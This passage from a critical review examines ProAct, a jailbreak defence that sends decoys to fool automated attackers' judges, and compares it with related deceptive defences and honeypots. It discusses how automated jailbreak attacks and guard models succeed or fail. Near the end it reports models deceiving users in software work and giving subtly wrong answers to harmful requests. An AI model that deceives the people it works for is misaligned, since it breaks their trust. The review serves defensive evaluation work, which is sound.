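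The abstract of the October version reports a reduction in attack success rate of "up to 92%". That figure comes from a single result, for PAIR attacks on Vicuna with AdvBench, where the success rate fell from 94% to 2%, or from 47 of 50 goals to one. This is a fall of 92 percentage points, or 98% in relative terms. Averaged over all attacks and benchmarks, the reductions ranged from 28 points on Llama 3 8B to 59 points on Vicuna.

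In the February version, the headline figure is 94%, and the average reductions range from 11 points on GPT-5-mini to 61 on Qwen-7B. An average can be small even if the decoys work, because ProAct has little to reduce when attacks rarely succeed on the undefended model. PAIR and TAP, which account for half of the Llama results, rarely succeeded on that model without ProAct, and the same may be true of GPT-5-mini.

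A larger test gives a more sober picture. AIR-Bench has 3,817 goals after filtering, and Zhao and colleagues ran two of the attacks on all of them, with GPT-OSS as the target. These are the results for X-Teaming:

| Defence | Attack success rate, 100 goals | Attack success rate, 3,817 goals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 88.7% |
| Intent analyser with plain refusals | – | 86.6% |
| ProAct | 28% | 53.9% |

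Zhao and colleagues write that their conclusions hold on the larger set. ProAct still helps, but the reduction is 35 points, compared with 61 on the small set. If the 100 goals were a random sample, a true rate of 54% would almost never produce a result as low as 28%. Either the small set was unusually favourable to ProAct or something else differed between the two runs. All the main results come from sets of 100 goals or fewer, so some may also be too favourable.

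The same test provides the best evidence that decoys help. When the intent analyser was paired with ordinary refusals instead, it barely reduced X-Teaming's success, so nearly all of the 35-point drop came from the decoys.

### How often the decoys fooled the attacker

An attack on a system with ProAct can fail even if no decoy fools the attacker, for instance because the target model refuses every prompt until the attempts run out. For AIR-Bench, Zhao and colleagues measured the share of successful defences in which the attacker's judge had accepted a decoy. They report an average of 69%, although a simple average of the 24 figures in their table is about 74%. The share was 78% for PAIR, 86% for TAP and 87% for X-Teaming, but only 44% for DAGR.

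The attack success rate fell from 35% to 19% when Zhao and colleagues switched the defender, which writes the decoys, from the small GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-5. The same change to either of the other components lowered it by only two or three percentage points. An operator could therefore use a strong model for writing decoys and cheaper ones for the rest.

In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues measured how often decoys got past the surrogate evaluator. A defender free to choose any style succeeded 91% of the time and needed 1.9 attempts on average. Defenders restricted to a single kind of code or symbol succeeded roughly 70% to 84% of the time.

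These attempts account for much of ProAct's token use. For each one, the defender writes a decoy and the evaluator votes on it several times. Most of this work happens only after the monitor has flagged a request, but in the October version the intent analyser also reads every harmless request. But when an attack stops after one decoy, the operator avoids answering dozens of further prompts.

The decoys probably benefited from the test setup, in which ProAct's surrogate evaluator was the same model as the judge it stood in for. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the attackers' prompts, judged the replies for them, and by default ran all three of ProAct's components. The surrogate and the judge had different instructions, and the decoys also got past GPT-5 when it served as the evaluator, so they do not depend entirely on one model's weaknesses. But the success rates in the main tests are for attackers whose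 judge ProAct could imitate unusually well.

### ProAct beside other layers

Zhao and colleagues also added ProAct to three existing kinds of defence, with GPT-4.1-mini as the target. Self-Reminder is the safety reminder in the system prompt that Xu and colleagues also tested. AutoDefense is an output filter in which several model agents, three in this test, examine each answer before the user sees it. For an input filter, they used ProAct's own intent analyser and had it send ordinary refusals. The next table gives the average attack success rates over the four benchmarks:

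| Other defence | DAGR, without ProAct | DAGR, with ProAct | X-Teaming, without ProAct | X-Teaming, with ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 37% | 91% | 57% |
| Self-Reminder | 33% | 24% | 80% | 15% |
| Input filter | 55% | 35% | 66% | 20% |
| AutoDefense | 46% | 35% | 15% | 1% |

ProAct lowered the average in every row. But among defences used as a single layer, Self-Reminder, which takes only a few sentences, did slightly better against DAGR, and AutoDefense did much better against X-Teaming.

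The claim that ProAct can reduce the success rate of the latest attacks to 0% is based on combining it with AutoDefense. With both defences, X-Teaming's success rate fell to 0–4%, depending on the benchmark, but DAGR's was still 28–39%. In the February version, the rates are 0–2% for X-Teaming and 30–41% for DAGR.

If AutoDefense and ProAct each cut attack success by the same proportion when combined as they do alone, using both should leave success rates of about 9% for X-Teaming and 20% for DAGR. The actual rates were 1% for X-Teaming, far lower than predicted, and 35% for DAGR, far higher.

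Some of these figures should be treated with caution because the October version seems to contain an error. On three of the benchmarks, PAIR and TAP nearly always failed against GPT-OSS and succeeded much more often against GPT-4.1-mini. On HarmBench the pattern is reversed, possibly because the two columns were swapped. A swap would not change the averages over all six models, but it could affect the combination tests, which use the GPT-4.1-mini column.

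The input filter and ProAct use the same analyser, so comparing them shows what decoys add to plain refusals. Leaving out HarmBench changes this comparison considerably. On the other three benchmarks, X-Teaming succeeded 68% of the time against the filter and 69% against ProAct, so the decoys did not help. Against DAGR, they cut the success rate from 55% to 34%. Decoys did help a lot against X-Teaming in the large test on GPT-OSS, which suggests that their value depends on the target model as well as the attack.

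Self-Reminder, the least resource-intensive of the three comparison defences, has since been tested on a quite different task. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which measures how often models deceive people during software development, reports that the reminder cut what it calls active deception from 63% to 18% across four models, and passive deception from 79% to 40%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. The effect again varied greatly between models, and Kimi-K2.6 still had a passive deception rate of 83% with the reminder.

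### Counting successes when the judge is the target

Zhao and colleagues take their attack success rates from the attack frameworks' own reports. For most defences this is merely imprecise, since judges make mistakes. But ProAct works by making those reports wrong, because the framework records a success when its judge accepts a decoy. If the researchers had counted these reports without correction, a perfect set of decoys would have produced an attack success rate of 100%.

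The published rates are low, so Zhao and colleagues must have removed the false successes, but they do not say how. They may have counted every decoy reply from ProAct as a failure, which would be simple and fairly reliable because those replies can be identified. Somebody would still have to confirm that the decoys were harmless and that the remaining successes, with and without ProAct, were real.

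The second check could change the results considerably. In a later study of a similar defence, *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, June 2026), GPTFuzzer counted 23 successes against an ordinary output filter on Vicuna, but on examination only 10 of those answers were harmful. If the frameworks in the ProAct tests overcounted to a similar degree, both the undefended rates and the reductions may be too high.

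The evidence on utility is also weak. Zhao and colleagues measured it with IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as those about an answer's format. GPT-4.1-mini's scores changed by at most one percentage point and Qwen-32B's by at most two. This shows that ProAct leaves ordinary answers almost unchanged, but in the February paper they did not test it on borderline harmless requests like those in XSTest.

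That omission matters more for ProAct than for most defences. A user who gets an unjustified refusal knows to rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but ProAct might give the same user meaningless symbols presented as a real answer. A pharmacist who asked about a dangerous dose, for example, might waste time trying to decode them, or stop trusting the system's other answers.

The paper also lacks tests of three other kinds:

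- An attacker who knows about the defence. All four frameworks revise their prompts in response to the target's replies, so these tests are harder than a static one. But none of the attackers knew that the target might send decoys, which falls short of the standard that Nasr and colleagues set for adaptive tests.
- Human attackers. All the attacks were programs, with a language model as their judge.
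- Prompt injection. ProAct's published results concern only jailbreaks.

These are gaps in the published evidence, and ProAct might do well if tested on any of them. No independent test of ProAct seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### The closest later test

Soosahabi and Namsani, who work at the network testing company Keysight, discuss ProAct but test their own version of the idea. When a guard model detects a harmful answer, their system replaces it with a friendly, wordy and useless reply on the same subject, followed by a question. They also work out mathematically why this might work better than a refusal.

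Suppose a guard misses a share $m$ of harmful answers, and the attacker's judge recognises a share $h$ of the ones that get through. In the worst case for the defender, every prompt would produce a harmful answer without the guard, so each attempt has a probability $mh$ of producing one that the attacker recognises. If the guard only blocks what it detects, an attacker who makes enough independent attempts is almost certain to succeed. With $m = 5\%$ and $h = 97\%$, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is over 99%.

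Now suppose the guard sends decoys, and a share $\gamma$ of them fool the attacker's judge. The attacker gets many more apparent successes, but only a fraction of them are real:

$$\eta = \frac{mh}{mh + \gamma(1-m)}.$$

With $\gamma = 71\%$ and the same values as before, $\eta$ is about 6.7%. An attacker who can check only one apparent success by hand therefore has at most a 6.7% chance of finding a real one, however many prompts the program tries. With $K$ checks, the limit is $1-(1-\eta)^K$, which is about 29% for five checks.

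Decoys make harmful answers harder to find without making them rarer. The protection disappears if attackers can easily check whether an answer is real, and Soosahabi and Namsani exclude such cases from their analysis. This limits how well the idea applies to prompt injection. If the planted instruction tells an agent to send an email, the attacker can see whether the email arrives.

The value of $\gamma$ varies widely between judges. Soosahabi and Namsani showed decoys for 500 AdvBench goals to six judges, some of them common in research. On average, the HarmBench classifier accepted 43% of the decoys as harmful, Llama Guard 3 accepted 98%, and the other four accepted between 63% and 85%. Anyone who trusted one of these judges to test a deceptive defence would conclude that the defence hardly worked.

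They then ran complete attacks on 50 AdvBench goals. Llama Guard 3 checked the answers, and the system replaced those it flagged with either a refusal or a decoy. Two newer language models examined the apparent successes that were not decoys, and the researchers settled any disagreements by hand. These are the results with Vicuna as the target:

| Attack | Refusals: claimed successes | Refusals: real successes | Decoys: claimed successes | Decoys: real successes |
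|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 23 | 10 | 48 | 0 |
| PAIR | 8 | 5 | 43 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| PAIR, with a judge that expects decoys | 8 | 5 | 37 | 2 |

GPTFuzzer reported twice as many successes against the decoys, but none was real. Its average run also fell from 37.5 rounds to 6.8. AutoDAN-Turbo counted few decoys as successes but still had no real ones, perhaps because the misleading scores misdirected its search. On a second target, a Llama 3 model with its refusals removed, real successes for the three standard attacks fell from 23 in 150 runs to one.

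The last row of the table reports the kind of test that ProAct lacks. Soosahabi and Namsani warned PAIR's judge that the target might send cooperative but useless replies, and required it to confirm each success. The decoys still fooled it 35 times. Real successes rose from none to two of the 50 goals (4%), which is fewer than the five (10%) with refusals. With so few goals, that difference could easily be chance.

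In the paper's calculations, the limit on the attacker's success also depends heavily on the judge. The strictest combination of judges tested accepted only 8% of the decoys, but it also rejected 18% of the harmful answers. With this combination and a guard that misses 5% of harmful answers, the limit with one check rises to 35%. If the guard misses only 1%, the limit is 9%, so good detection remains more important than good decoys.

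The study shares several of ProAct's gaps. Soosahabi and Namsani did not use human attackers, test prompt injection or study the effect on innocent users. They point out that decoys do not add false alarms, because decoys and refusals respond to the same detections. However, an innocent user who triggers a false alarm receives a decoy instead of a refusal, and Soosahabi and Namsani accept that a clear refusal may sometimes be necessary as a warning or explanation.

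### Other defences that deceive

In the same month as ProAct, a separate team, Wu, Wang and Liao (2025), proposed using decoys to find out what a user wants. In *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, they trained a small model to add a vague but tempting follow-up question to the target model's safe reply. A user with bad intentions may reveal them by answering, which gives the system better grounds to step in. A filter also removes usable details from the main answer.

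Wu and colleagues report that this system stopped 98% of conversational attacks, compared with 20% for GPT-4o's own safeguards. Their test set contained no harmless conversations, so they could not measure how often the system refuses needlessly. They describe the paper as a very simple preprint and promise larger experiments.

Li, Lin and colleagues (January 2026) went further in *HoneyTrap*, which uses four cooperating agents. One delays the attacker with ambiguous replies, one writes decoys, one studies the conversation record, and one coordinates the others. Their test set has 100 hostile and 100 harmless conversations, each 3 to 10 turns long. The harmless ones can reveal whether the defence harms ordinary users. They report that the system cut attack success by an average of 69% compared with earlier defences on four models, without affecting harmless requests. They also say it held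 up against an attacker who adapted to it.

ProAct is meant to end an attack at once, while HoneyTrap is meant to keep the attacker busy. One of HoneyTrap's two new measures is how much time and computing the attack uses up, so a long conversation would be a success by that measure but a failure for ProAct. Comparing the two defences would require a common measure, such as the share of attacks that end with real harmful content.

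*DoubtProbe* (2026) presents a defence that has several parts but does not deceive attackers. It combines a check on the structure of a request with a check on its meaning. The paper first tested the defence with prepared prompts and then, because those cannot respond to a defence, ran three automated attackers against the complete system. Like the frameworks in the ProAct tests, these attackers learned from the system's replies. They succeeded between 4% and 22% of the time on Qwen2.5-72B.

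ProAct and HoneyTrap work outside the target model, so anyone with the model's weights can run it without these defences. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a way to put the deception into the weights themselves. The model refuses harmful requests as usual, but if somebody edits the weights to remove the refusals, it gives fluent answers that contain a serious mistake.

Russinovich achieves this by simulating the edit during training and rewarding false answers only in the edited state. In a harmless experiment, a model trained this way wrote a marker phrase in 0.55% of its replies before the edit and 99.98% after it. With ordinary training, those rates were 78% and 0.14%.

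Seven of the eight models that Russinovich tested met the targets set in advance. Between 51% and 90% of their answers to dangerous requests contained a fatal flaw once the refusals were gone. The aim is to make the model too unreliable to trust, since acting on a wrong answer in chemistry or biology wastes time and money. The method does not keep all correct information from an attacker. On one model, combining 64 answers to the same request produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests, and some other models leaked considerably more.

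These decoys could also leak correct details, because each is designed to change one critical detail in an otherwise correct answer. ProAct's decoys mostly avoid this risk because a string of meaningless symbols contains no correct details. Russinovich says safe deployment would need closer supervision of what the decoys contain.

Computer security has long used deception, such as honeypots, which are fake systems built to attract intruders. Russinovich draws two requirements from that history. Attackers must be unable to tell a decoy from the real thing with the resources they have, and the decoy must remain useful after they learn that decoys are in use. ProAct's tests cover the first requirement only for automated judges and do not cover the second.

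Evidence from honeypots for AI agents suggests that the second requirement can be hard to meet. Unlike ProAct, these honeypots protect computer networks against agents that break into them. AgentSnare, for instance, adds fake files and services during an attack, and AgentTrap sends a series of consistent fake responses. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an AI penetration tester correctly identified common honeypots 19% of the time, and 97% of the time when its instructions included specific clues.

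Some models already produce decoys without being taught to. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* describes leading models that answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong or useless in practice. The tendency varies unpredictably, even between models of the same family, and more capable models do it better. A tester whose judge reads only the answers may therefore count these decoys as successful jailbreaks, even when no deceptive defence is running.
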